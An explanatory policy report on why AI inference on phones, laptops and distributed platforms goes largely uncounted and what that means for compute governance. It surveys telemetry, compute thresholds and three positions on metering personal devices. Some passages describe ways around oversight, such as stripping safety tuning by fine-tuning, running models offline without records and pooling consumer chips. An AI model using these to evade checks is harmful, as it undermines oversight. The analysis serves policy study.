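# Measuring AI inference on personal and distributed devices, and what the missing count means for compute governance

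## What AI inference is, where it runs and why governments count computing power

Inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce an output, such as a chatbot's reply or a label on a photograph. During training, which comes first, a developer passes large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The developer trains each version of a model once, on chips it owns or rents. Inference happens every time somebody uses the model, and it can run on any machine with enough memory to hold the model.

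Researchers can use chip sales, power use, bills and server logs to estimate how much inference happens in data centres, the buildings where companies keep large numbers of specialised chips. Most inference on phones, laptops and home computers goes unreported, so nobody knows the total. Several governments now regulate AI partly through computing hardware, and people who work on these policies disagree about how much the missing figure matters.

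A single response takes far less computation than a training run. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts training a recent leading model at about 10²⁶ calculations and a chatbot's response at about 10¹⁴, so a trillion responses would equal one training run. Widely used models produce so many responses that inference can still use more in total than training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites company figures that put inference at 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021 and at 65% for a Meta language model in 2022. Those figures are old, and they cover the companies' own operations, not their customers' devices.

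### Tokens, weights and the cost of an answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. The model produces its answer one token at a time, repeating the calculation for each.

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For each token the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) is an early source for the resulting rule of about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. It puts training at about 6, because training adds a backward pass through the model that costs twice as much as the forward one. For inference:

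FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

An answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, takes 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP on a model with 8 billion parameters, a size that a good laptop can run. An answer of the same length takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a model with 100 billion active parameters, 12.5 times as much.

The word "active" matters because many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which only some of the weights are used for any one token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a model with 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active per token. By the rule, each of its tokens takes less arithmetic than a token from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, although it has nearly fifteen times as many weights. The inactive weights must still be stored. Google explains in its Gemma 4 documentation that the 26-billion-parameter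 version activates only 4 billion per token but needs all 26 billion in memory. A model that takes little arithmetic per token can therefore still be too large for a machine to hold.

The rule underestimates the computation needed for long texts because it omits attention, the step that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) adds a term for it: 4 × layers × attention heads × width of each head × tokens of context. For an 8-billion-parameter model of common design, with 32 layers and 32 heads of width 128, this term adds about 3% to the original estimate at 1,000 tokens of context and doubles it at roughly 30,000. In smaller models, attention becomes significant at shorter lengths. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) notes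 that it is already a non-trivial share of the computation when a 4-billion-parameter model writes answers of about 1,300 tokens. The rule is accurate enough for short exchanges, and most estimates of total AI use are based on it.

Two practices let people run AI models on ordinary machines. The first is the release of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Developers cannot revoke access to weights once they are published, as OpenAI acknowledges in its model card. The second is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. According to Google, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 needs 26.7 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, 13.4 at 8 bits and 6.7 at 4 bits, plus memory for the conversation itself. At 4 bits, the model fits on a mid-range laptop. OpenAI stored most of the weights of its smaller open model, which has 20.9 billion parameters, at 4.25 bits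 each so that it would run in 16 gigabytes of memory.

Quantisation can reduce a model's quality somewhat. To limit the loss, Google simulates the rounding during training. Its *Gemma 4 QAT models* reports that a phone version of the smallest Gemma 4 needs about 1 gigabyte of memory. Quantisation changes how much memory the weights fill and how quickly a chip can read them, but not the number of operations in the rule above.

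### Where inference runs

The best-known services run in large data centres. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this to the memory and computation needed by models such as those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Companies also run models on their own servers. The larger of OpenAI's two open models fits on a single data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital can run it on one machine and keep its records in the building.

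Local inference runs on hardware that the user holds, such as a phone, laptop or home computer. According to *Local Inference*, a textbook chapter from Baseten, which sells cloud inference, even expensive phones struggle with models above one or two billion parameters, while an Apple desktop computer can have 512 gigabytes of memory and high-end personal machines can run heavily quantised models of more than 100 billion. Local inference works without a network connection, keeps the user's data on the device and costs the app's developer nothing per answer. But personal devices are slower than data-centre chips and have worse cooling, and inference drains their batteries. A single app can already use both the device and the cloud without the user noticing, and Baseten expects apps to split the work this way, with small models and quick queries on the device and heavier jobs in the cloud.

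Models also run inside other products. *TENET* (2025), a paper on chip design, lists companion robots, wearable health monitors and cars that interpret their surroundings. Most of these serve one person or a few at a time.

A distributed platform is a service or network that runs AI work on machines belonging to many separate owners, such as a gaming computer whose owner rents it out when it is idle. That computer is in a home rather than a data centre, but the inference is not local because the person who reads the answer may be on another continent.

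Writers often group much of this under the term "edge", but they define it differently. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) counts any device or server that produces results without contacting the cloud, including a company's on-site machines. More commonly, an edge device is a computer at or near the place of use, such as a phone, PC, car or camera. Two estimates of "edge AI" may therefore cover different sets of machines.

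### Five quantities that people confuse

It is easy to confuse five different measures of how much AI people use. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* includes all five. Published in early 2025 by a research organisation that tracks AI computing, it estimates the electricity used by a typical query to the GPT-4o model. It assumes the model has 100 billion active parameters and runs on an H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts often compare other chips with.

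| Quantity | Value in Epoch AI's example | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (FLOP/s) for one chip | Setting a ceiling on what the owner could run |
| Computing work done | 10¹⁴ FLOP | Comparing models of different sizes, and inference with training |
| Tokens | 500 written | Measuring the volume of text; billing |
| Requests | 1 | Showing how often people turn to AI |
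| Energy | 0.3 watt-hours | Planning power supply; estimating emissions |

At full speed, the chip would finish the work in a tenth of a second. Epoch AI assumes the chip runs at 10% of its maximum rate, known as its utilisation, so the work takes one second of chip time. It then multiplies that time by the combined power draw of the chip and its share of the building. Epoch AI describes the 10% as a rough assumption, and any estimate of work that starts from chip sales needs a similar figure.

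Utilisation is low because a chip has to read the weights from memory as well as do the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets out the simplest case, in which the time to produce a token is whichever of these is longer:

- time to read the weights = bytes per weight × parameters ÷ memory speed
- time for the arithmetic = 2 × parameters × simultaneous requests ÷ FLOP/s

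A chip can read a model's weights once and use them for many requests. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, and with 16-bit weights it spends as long reading as computing when it handles roughly 300 requests at once. A busy data centre can gather that many, but a home computer usually has one user. Baseten gives the memory speed of the Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card, as 1,792 gigabytes per second. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fills 4 gigabytes, so the card can produce at most about 450 tokens per second for that user. That is about 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the card's rated speed, and for most of the day the card does no inference. The installed capacity of personal devices is therefore a very poor guide to how much inference they do.

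The computing work needed to produce a token also varies widely, because models differ so much in size. The 10¹⁴ FLOP that yield 500 tokens in Epoch AI's example would yield 6,250 on an 8-billion-parameter model. If laptops and phones produced half of the world's tokens with models of that size, and data centres produced the other half with models like the one in Epoch AI's example, the devices would do about 7% of the computing work. How large local use appears therefore depends heavily on whether a study counts tokens or computing work.

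Requests are the least precise measure, because one request can use far more energy than another. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* reports that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an energy figure for an "average" ChatGPT query, experts objected that nobody had defined one. Epoch AI estimates that a query with a 10,000-token document attached takes about 2.5 watt-hours, and one with 100,000 tokens takes almost 40, over a hundred times the typical figure.

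Energy has the advantage that a meter can record it, but estimates differ in what they include. Ostrovsky's estimate for a short message to a free chatbot is 0.6 watt-hours, twice Epoch AI's earlier figure, and includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

### Why governments count computing power

Compute governance is policy that influences AI by measuring, reporting, restricting or allocating computing hardware and its use. "Compute" can mean the hardware itself or the work it performs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of work, measured in FLOP, to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

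*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through computing power. Data, algorithms and trained models can be copied at almost no cost once they are public, but chips cannot. Computing power is detectable because large clusters of chips fill buildings the size of several football fields and draw as much power as a town. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speeds. Its supply also depends on a few firms. When the paper was written, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML made the lithography machines that TSMC relied on.

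Compute is also linked to capability. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors, and the improvement is fairly regular, so officials may want to examine a model produced by a very large training run. The link is loose, partly because algorithms also improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms add the equivalent of a doubling of training compute about every nine months, and it recommends using compute as a first filter, followed by closer scrutiny.

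Governments have used or considered four main instruments:

- **Training-compute thresholds** attach duties to models whose training exceeded a set amount of work. The European Union's AI Act sets the line at 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order set a reporting line at 10²⁶ before its revocation in January 2025.
- **Export controls** restrict who may buy advanced chips. The United States has limited sales to China since October 2022, and BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge, has now extended the controls to remote use of such chips through data centres in third countries.
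- **Customer checks** require cloud providers to verify who is renting large amounts of computing power, much as banks verify account holders.
- **Limits on total compute** would cap the work that a chip, a company or a country may perform. They remain proposals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes designs for chips that count their own operations and stop at a limit, and judges that they still need years of research.

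The thresholds now in force concern training, which is why Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls current practice "a governance of training". Compute governance covers inference mainly through the hardware it runs on, and the case Sastry and colleagues make for governing hardware is strongest for large installations. They expected a large amount of inference to run on devices such as phones, but did not expect those devices to run the most powerful models. They also conceded that compute governance would be less effective for small deployments, especially once a model's weights are public, because many people can then run it without centrally owned hardware. They advised leaving small-scale computing out of the rules entirely, partly to protect privacy.

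## Why data-centre inference leaves records and local inference does not

Suppose somebody asks a commercial chatbot that runs in a data centre to summarise a long letter from a landlord, then asks an open-weight model on a laptop to do the same. The answers may be similar, but the chatbot request leaves entries in the systems of several companies, while the laptop request may leave none outside the laptop.

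### The request in a data centre

The chatbot request starts from an account, so the provider holds a login and often a payment method and a history of past use. If the request comes through another company's app, that company holds the user's account, and the AI provider may know only the app's developer.

The request then passes through a gateway, a program that checks who sent it and forwards it to a model. Gateways record spending because someone has to pay for each answer. LiteLLM is one such gateway, and *Prometheus metrics*, part of its manual, describes a running total of spending that the operator can break down by end user, access key, team and model.

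Next, a scheduler assigns the request to a chip, usually together with other people's requests, and a serving program runs the model. NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo, software that spreads this work over many chips, gives an example of a counter of completed requests for each model, with separate totals for answers that ended naturally and answers that hit a length limit. A sample in Red Hat's *Viewing AI Inference Server metrics* shows that vLLM, a common serving program, also counts the tokens it processes at each step. Operators use such counters to find faults and to decide how many chips to buy. Some send much more detailed data to an outside monitoring company. Grafana's *Data handling and privacy* lists full prompts and answers, token use and timing among the data its AI monitoring service stores for customers.

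Sensors on a data-centre chip measure its load and power draw, and the operator's software can log the readings. If the operator rents the chip, the cloud company also has a record of the rental. Many providers charge developers by the token, so the invoice is a usage record too, and the provider and the developer each keep a copy. Finally, the electricity meter records how much power the whole building drew, though the utility cannot tell one request from another, or inference from training.

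Outsiders can see very little of the record that data-centre inference leaves. Users see a chat history and perhaps a bill. Operators keep nearly everything else private, partly for commercial reasons and partly to protect customers, so the public has only estimates of data-centre inference. A government with the legal power could order a company to produce its counts, but for much local inference no company has a count.

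### The same request on a laptop

The laptop request depends on a download that may have happened months earlier. The model file usually comes from a hub such as Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, and the hub's servers can log the transfer. Arm's *Privacy Policy* for a phone app that runs language models describes the usual arrangement, in which the app sends no prompts or answers to any server but Hugging Face may see the download. Users can avoid this by getting the file elsewhere and importing it by hand. *Offline Operation*, from the maker of LM Studio, a popular desktop program for local models, calls this "sideloading".

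No single host has a record of all model downloads. llama.cpp is open-source software for running language models on ordinary computers. Its server program can fetch a model from Hugging Face, Docker Hub or any other web address, according to Debian's August 2026 manual, *llama-server*.

After the download, the laptop needs no network connection. The program loads the weights into memory and writes the summary. In llama.cpp's server, the page of usage counters and the log of prompts are both off by default. Ollama, another widely used program, keeps a log on the computer. According to OpenUsage, a tool that collects usage figures from AI programs, the log records how many requests arrived but not how many tokens the model processed. Any saved conversations are on the user's disk, and the user can delete them.

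By default, llama.cpp's server and Ollama accept requests only from the machine they run on. An owner can open either one to the internet, and network scans can find some of the machines exposed this way, but they miss those that keep the default setting.

Nobody bills users for answers from a model running on their own device. A laptop that draws 60 watts for 30 seconds uses half a watt-hour, about what a 2,000-watt kettle uses in one second. The household meter combines this with all the other electricity used in the home. A gaming computer running a model all day would visibly raise the reading, but so would one running games all day. The same graphics chip is also used to play and edit video, so even a record that the chip was busy would not show that it was running a model.

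That leaves the download as the main trace, but it is weak evidence of how much a model is used. Many people try a model once and delete it, while a heavy user could get a million answers from a single copy. At the top speed calculated earlier for an RTX 5090 gaming card and an 8-billion-parameter model, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 26 days. An office can also download a file once and copy it to 500 laptops, so the download count understates the number of copies.

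Automated software tests inflate counts, because they may install the same program or download the same model every time they run. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent program, sends no usage reports when it detects such a test because, according to its documentation, the tests "would outnumber real operators by orders of magnitude". This warning concerns installations of one program, but tests could distort counts of model downloads in the same way.

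### What the main systems report to their makers

A program can run a model locally and still send usage data, known as telemetry, to its maker. The makers of the main systems generally promise that prompts and answers from local models stay on the device, but they differ in whether they count the requests.

The table draws on the llama.cpp manual, the privacy policies of LM Studio (updated in October 2026) and Ollama (March 2026), and documentation from Apple, Google and Microsoft.

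| System | What may leave the device during local use | Who receives it | Can the user refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Requests to download models; the manual lists no usage reports | The site that hosts the model | Yes, with an offline mode |
| LM Studio | Model searches, downloads and update checks | LM Studio and the model's host | Yes, by working offline and importing models |
| Ollama | App version, request counts and download details | Ollama | The policy names no switch |
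| Apple Intelligence | Aggregated trends | Apple | Yes; Apple collects them only from users who opt in |
| Google's ML Kit | Type of event, size of input and output, speed | Google | The documentation names no switch for users |
| Microsoft's ONNX Runtime | Number and duration of model runs, by type of chip | Microsoft | Windows asks for consent; app developers can also turn it off |

LM Studio has no telemetry on local use, and its maker cannot retrieve a local user's data even when that user asks for it. The company can see from update checks which operating systems and app versions people have, so it can estimate how many machines open the program, but not how many answers they produce.

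Ollama's *Privacy Policy* is less clear. The company reserves the right to collect "request counts" but does not specify whether these cover local requests, requests to its cloud models or both. Ollama documents a setting that disables cloud models and web search, but it does not say whether the setting also stops the counts. If the counts include local requests, Ollama may hold one of the better private records of local use.

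Gemini Nano, a small language model for Android phones, runs inside a system service called AICore. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore keeps no record of inputs or outputs and has no direct access to the internet. Its traffic goes through a separate open-source component, which can also carry aggregate statistics. Google's *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) explains that, to produce these statistics, the phone receives a calculation, performs it on local data and returns only the result.

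Apps reach Gemini Nano through a second layer, a developer toolkit called ML Kit, which does report usage. Google's *Terms & Privacy* states that ML Kit sends Google metrics on performance and utilisation, and that app developers are responsible for telling their users. The metrics cover the toolkit's generative features, including summarising, rewriting and free-form prompts. With the sizes of inputs and outputs, Google could probably estimate fairly well how much text Android apps process this way. Google does not pass the data to third parties.

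Microsoft comes closest to measuring inference on personal computers. Many Windows apps run models with its ONNX Runtime. *Privacy*, a note that accompanies the runtime, says that telemetry is on by default in the official Windows versions and that copies people compile themselves collect nothing. Windows sends the data to Microsoft "based on user consent". Microsoft's *Diagnostics, feedback, and privacy in Windows* divides diagnostic data into required and optional classes, but *Privacy* does not specify which class covers these reports, so it is unclear whether declining optional data stops them.

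In 2026 Microsoft's engineers wanted to know which types of chip were being used by apps for inference, "and how much". Their code change, *Add EP and hardware device type to Windows ML telemetry*, added a regular report of how many times a model had run, for how long, and on which type of chip. A run is roughly one pass through the model. An image classifier can label a photograph in one run, while a language model typically needs about one run for every token it writes. The report has no field for the number of parameters, so Microsoft would need other data to convert runs into FLOP.

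Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local* describes a kit that uses the same runtime and lets developers build local models into apps. Prompts and outputs stay on the device, and users can choose to share logs when they report a problem. Microsoft refers readers to the product terms for any other diagnostic data.

Windows also has a page that shows users which apps have recently asked to use its built-in AI models. *See Text and Image Generation Recent Activity by Apps in Windows 11*, a tutorial, describes a list covering the last seven days, with controls to block individual apps. People can easily misread this list. Windows Latest's *Windows 11's Text and image generation privacy page* (2026) pointed out that widely shared screenshots showed apps with permission to use the models but a count of zero requests, meaning that the apps had not run a model.

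### Requests that may use the device, a server or both

Many products now divide the work between device and cloud, as Baseten expected. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, describes computer makers promoting this arrangement at a June trade show and notes that the company that controls the interface may also control where each request goes. On Apple's devices, a local model identifies the most important notifications, while the image generator sends its descriptions to Apple's servers. Google offers developers a tool that switches to a cloud model when Gemini Nano is unavailable. Ollama and LM Studio, both known for local use, now offer cloud models in the same programs.

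Server records of a hybrid product omit whatever the device handled alone. The same is true of the report Apple offers users, which lists the requests their device sent to Apple's servers. On a Mac, it can cover the last 15 minutes or the last seven days. When staff at 9to5Mac checked their reports, all were empty. The site suggested that either they rarely used the features or their devices had handled everything, and an empty report is consistent with either.

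Combining device and server records can count some requests twice. Suppose an app receives 100 requests. The device answers 60 itself, the app sends 30 straight to a server, and the device attempts the last 10 before passing them to the server. If the device and the server each record every request they handle, the combined total is 110.

| Who is counting | Requests counted |
|---|---|
| The app's developer | 100 |
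| The maker of the device software | 70 |
| The server's operator | 40 |
| An analyst who adds device and server records | 110 |

The server's operator misses 60 requests, and the analyst counts 10 requests twice. The correct total is 100 for requests people made, but an estimate of computing work or energy should use all 110 model runs, including the failed attempts.

To remove the overlap from a count of requests, an analyst would have to match the two sets of records, and privacy protections often prevent that. Apple may record the approximate size of a request that reaches its servers, the feature used and the time taken, but it does not link these to a user's account. According to an earlier version of Apple's privacy page, the user's report includes requests passed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI's servers also handle. Ollama's local program can likewise pass requests to the company's cloud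 models, so adding its local log to the cloud records could count those requests twice.

Developers may have incomplete records even of the inference their apps run in the cloud. *Prepare for Google Play's data disclosure requirements*, from Google's app-development service Firebase, describes monitoring that the developer must switch on and that records prompts, outputs and usage figures for only a sample of requests.

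A software update can also change routing by moving a feature from a company's servers to its customers' phones. The server count then falls even if people use the feature as much as before, and anyone relying on server records would wrongly conclude that AI use had declined.

### Four reasons for missing data

Some figures are missing because nobody recorded them. When someone runs llama.cpp with its default settings, nothing keeps a total of the answers it produces. A court order or a new disclosure law cannot recover those numbers. Better measurement could cover only future use, and it would require changing the software or the device.

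Companies keep other figures private, including Google's ML Kit metrics, Microsoft's run counts and most data-centre logs. A disclosure rule could reveal these figures without any new measurement, but they would include only what those systems cover. Microsoft's telemetry, for example, covers only Windows and misses apps that run models with other software.

Companies also publish figures that don't directly measure computing work. To estimate that work from a download count, an analyst needs to know how many requests each copy served, how many tokens each request involved and how many active parameters the model had. Data-centre companies create the same difficulty when they announce monthly token totals without giving model sizes.

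Finally, some people and companies hide usage on purpose, often for good reasons. DuckDuckGo offers chat models that run on Tinfoil's servers. DuckDuckGo anonymizes the requests, and Tinfoil processes them in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the computer that the host cannot inspect, so Tinfoil cannot read the prompts or answers. Tinfoil can presumably still see how long its machines run and how much power they use, so the arrangement hides content and identity much better than volume.

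An outsider cannot tell deliberate concealment from ordinary use on a personal device. Someone who wants to evade a rule and someone who wants to work on a train can both copy a model from a friend's disk and run it offline, and neither leaves a record with anyone else.

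## Three views of how much the missing count matters

Writers on compute governance hold three views on whether governments need to count AI use on personal devices. Some think counts from data centres are enough. Others think that without this count, governments miss a growing way around the rules. A third group objects to measuring use on personal devices at all.

Most of these writers set out to answer a related question about chip design, cloud rules or the release of open-weight models, and their view of how much the missing count matters follows from their answer. The premises below are numbered 1 to 14 so that readers can match later evidence to each one.

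### Data-centre counts are enough

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make a detailed case for exempting consumer devices. They examine a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and let the chip's owner prove to others, including rival governments, what the chip had been doing. If countries agreed to fit this processor to data-centre chips, they would also have to decide what to do about gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie expect that they could leave them out. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds an argument about how much computing power newer models need. Together the case has five premises:

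1. The most dangerous models will be those of the developers with the most computing power, so rules can concentrate on large data centres.
2. Nobody could gather enough consumer chips to rival a data centre without attracting notice.
3. People who misuse consumer chips will not have the weights of the most powerful models.
4. Governments cannot recall the consumer chips already sold, so restricting new ones would cost more than it gained.
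5. As models do more computation for each answer, having the weights matters less and having large amounts of computing power matters more.

Aarne and Petrie accept that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips, and may be better value. But the cards are spread among millions of buyers. A company or government that wanted a data centre's worth would have to buy so much of the supply that inspectors or intelligence agencies would probably notice. Aarne and Petrie would add some light checks, such as asking distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. They also suggest a small tax on features that make cards useful in clusters, such as fast networking.

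But nobody needs to stockpile cards if software can pool them while they stay with their owners. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari points to distributed platforms such as Petals and Bittensor, which already do this for inference. Aarne and Petrie reply that training a very powerful model across home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. Their reply covers only training, and Ord notes that inference is easier to spread over many sites.

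The argument about recalls supposes that even small amounts of computing power turn out to be dangerous, and that governments might therefore want the security processor in gaming cards too. The cards already in people's homes would lack it, and a malicious user would use one of those. Governments would still have to rely on police and intelligence work, while the restriction burdened trade and ordinary buyers. This is a good argument against controlling consumer chips, but it has little bearing on counting their use, since a survey of owners requires no recall. Aarne and Petrie also want governments to tighten the limits if computing outside their system proves more dangerous than expected. To judge that danger, governments would need some information about what people run there.

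The premise about weights is the easiest to attack. Aarne and Petrie assume that secure hardware will stop people from stealing powerful models, but anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the open-weight GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. R Street, a free-market think tank, mentions this result while arguing against fear of open models, but the result also undermines the claim that misusers will lack good models. Such a model may still not fit on a home computer.

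Aarne and Petrie answer that better algorithms help developers with large data centres as well as those with small ones, so the best-equipped developers should stay ahead. Those developers can then use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones, and governments need only keep control of the frontier as it moves. This argument depends on defenders using their lead quickly enough, for example to repair software flaws before attackers can find them with a downloaded model.

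Ord's argument concerns models that improve when they do more work on each answer, by reasoning at length or making many attempts. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that increasing inference tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing initial training three to ten times, though the gains often level off. If developers rely on this method, a downloaded model will perform only as well as its owner's hardware allows. Open-weight models would then become somewhat less useful and less risky. Stealing a closed model would also bring less benefit, because the thief would still have to pay the high cost of running it.

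Ord allows an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and who can wait for the results. At the top speed calculated earlier for an RTX 5090 gaming card and an 8-billion-parameter model, 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, run one after another, would take about six hours. A thousand problems of that size would take more than eight months. Needing heavy inference therefore makes it hard for a home user to run a large service, but does much less to stop someone with a single problem.

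The argument also depends on whether developers use the extra inference during deployment or training. In training, they can have a model reason at length and then train a new model to reach the same answers without the reasoning. If that works, anyone who downloads the new model's weights gets the improvement. Ord also expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective, because inference needs no single huge site and more companies can therefore supply it.

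Sastry and colleagues favour a similar exemption and add that it would help to avoid concentrating power. They think officials can tell industrial-scale AI computing from other computing with minimally intrusive inspections. Writing the exemption into law is harder. For example, the Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Its supporters maintain that it covers only data-centre-grade chips, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. But PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs* pointed out that the bill applied to whole export-control classes, which have included the RTX 4090 gaming card since 2023.

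### Uncounted inference weakens the rules

The opposing camp starts from the places where regulators can act. A company that serves a model over the internet can check its customers, filter answers and close accounts. Ansari argues that compression onto consumer hardware displaces this "regulatory chokepoint". The word "displacement" here means a shift of AI use from a place where somebody measures or regulates it to one where nobody does. The case has four premises:

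6. Capabilities that once needed a data centre are moving onto consumer hardware.
7. Rules on AI use work through the companies that serve models, and local use involves no such company.
8. Many small deployments add up to a significant amount of AI use, and their share is growing.
9. Responsibility for local models is spread over thousands of owners, while all of them depend on a few model families.

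Ansari describes three ways a model can gain capability after its initial training. It can do more inference per answer, it can work through software that gives it tools and a memory, and developers can compress it to run on cheaper machines. A home user can combine all three.

A home user can also undo the safety behaviour that a developer built into a model's weights. This can be done by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. A commercial service may still catch the harmful answer with a separate filter, and the company can suspend the account, but someone running an altered model on a laptop controls every filter around it. Losing the intermediary is therefore more serious than a gap in record-keeping, because it also removes these checks.

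*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a narrower version of the argument. Rules based on computing power work well for companies that train the most advanced models, but they give officials fewer ways to influence small models that people download and adapt. The paper's example is Qwen3.5, a family of models released in February 2026 with official instructions and quantised versions for local use. Rules on the finished product may still apply. For instance, a clinic that runs a diagnostic model on its own computer must obey medical law whether or not anyone counts its requests.

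For models run locally, Ansari relies instead on controls built into the chips. Aarne and Petrie have already argued against putting such controls in consumer chips, because so many unmodified ones are in circulation. A government that adopted both proposals would therefore have no technical control over a model on a home computer. The exemption camp can accept this result. Aarne and Petrie expect malicious users to keep some access to unregistered computing power, but think this probably would not stop governments from controlling the most powerful models.

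Ansari replies, citing research by Mueller, that many small deployments may together match a single large one, although each is too small to detect. The total matters more for some purposes than others. A million people drafting emails with AI on their laptops could use a great deal of computing power, and a government would need to know about them to tell whether customers had left a regulated cloud service. But their combined computing power would not give any one of them a more dangerous model.

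There is little evidence that the share of inference run outside the cloud is growing. Ansari writes that oversight through cloud companies is losing "a growing share of the deployed inference base", and supports this with work by Alexander and by Puri on how quickly open-weight models are approaching the best closed ones. That work concerns what the models can do, and people may keep using a cloud service because it is faster or more convenient, even when a local model would be good enough. Only usage data could confirm the trend.

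*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, and the internet-scanning company Censys, examines who can respond when something goes wrong. The researchers found about 175,000 machines whose owners had opened Ollama to the internet. They call the result a "governance inversion". A commercial service is run by one company, which can suspend a user or repair a fault. When the machine is an exposed home server, investigators may see harmful activity but be unable to identify the owner, and no contract lets them disconnect the machine. An attacker can also send work to a stranger's computer and leave the stranger to pay for the electricity.

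But the owners mostly run the same few model families, often compressed in the same way, so a single flaw could affect a large share of the machines at once. SentinelLABS concludes that the release decisions of a few labs affect thousands of networks that the labs will never observe.

The study provides stronger evidence about responsibility than about the quantity of inference. It covers only exposed machines, many of them in commercial data centres. SentinelLABS does not regard open weights as inherently a problem. It recommends monitoring models after release and improving procedures for reporting flaws and coordinating responses to misuse. Governments could introduce most of these measures without knowing how many tokens each machine produces.

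Governments may be able to act through the few suppliers that local inference depends on. Lee and Li (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied the llama.cpp project and found that local inference lets more people take part but shifts control to chip makers, model distributors and the project's core maintainers. Hugging Face took over the project in February 2026. A regulator could question these few organisations much more easily than it could millions of users. It could ask which file formats and chips the software supports and how many copies of a model people download, but it would learn much less about how often anyone runs them.

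### Personal devices should not be metered

Objections to metering draw on the work of civil-liberties groups, free-market think tanks, cybersecurity specialists and companies that build or use open models. Their reasons differ, and some have commercial interests in the outcome. Put together, their case has five premises:

10. People have a right to own and use computers, and a government must justify any limit on it.
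11. A meter that governments could trust would need a kind of access to the device that threatens privacy and security.
12. Monitoring and restrictions push people towards tools that outsiders cannot see.
13. The amount of computing reveals little about the harm it does.
14. Governments can protect the public by acting on developers, uses or harms.

The claim about rights has already entered American law. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025, according to the Mackinac Center's *Right to Compute Moves Forward in Other States*, and several other states considered bills in 2026. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, would permit restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources only if they were "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The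 State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* applies the principle to smartphones, laptops and home servers as well as large AI models. It is unclear whether such a law would forbid mandatory metering. Having to report a total does not stop anyone from computing, but opponents could argue that the requirement still burdens the right.

Civil-liberties groups are more concerned with what a device reveals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants laws that minimise the personal data AI companies collect, and wants companies to resist bulk surveillance and insist on warrants. It also argues that AI features built into phones should never read encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. These demands would count heavily against a meter that recorded prompts, and less against a regional total with no names or text. A device that reported its own daily total would fall between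 the two, because the figure would reveal something about the owner's habits.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes monitoring inside the chip on security grounds. Ball grants that it would have one real advantage, since developers of open-weight models cannot monitor how people use them and would no longer need to. But Ball argues that it would at least create a government-mandated security vulnerability in advanced AI chips, and at worst let the state watch all the AI computing done on them. Ball cites as precedent the Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, which exploited wiretap systems that US law had required.

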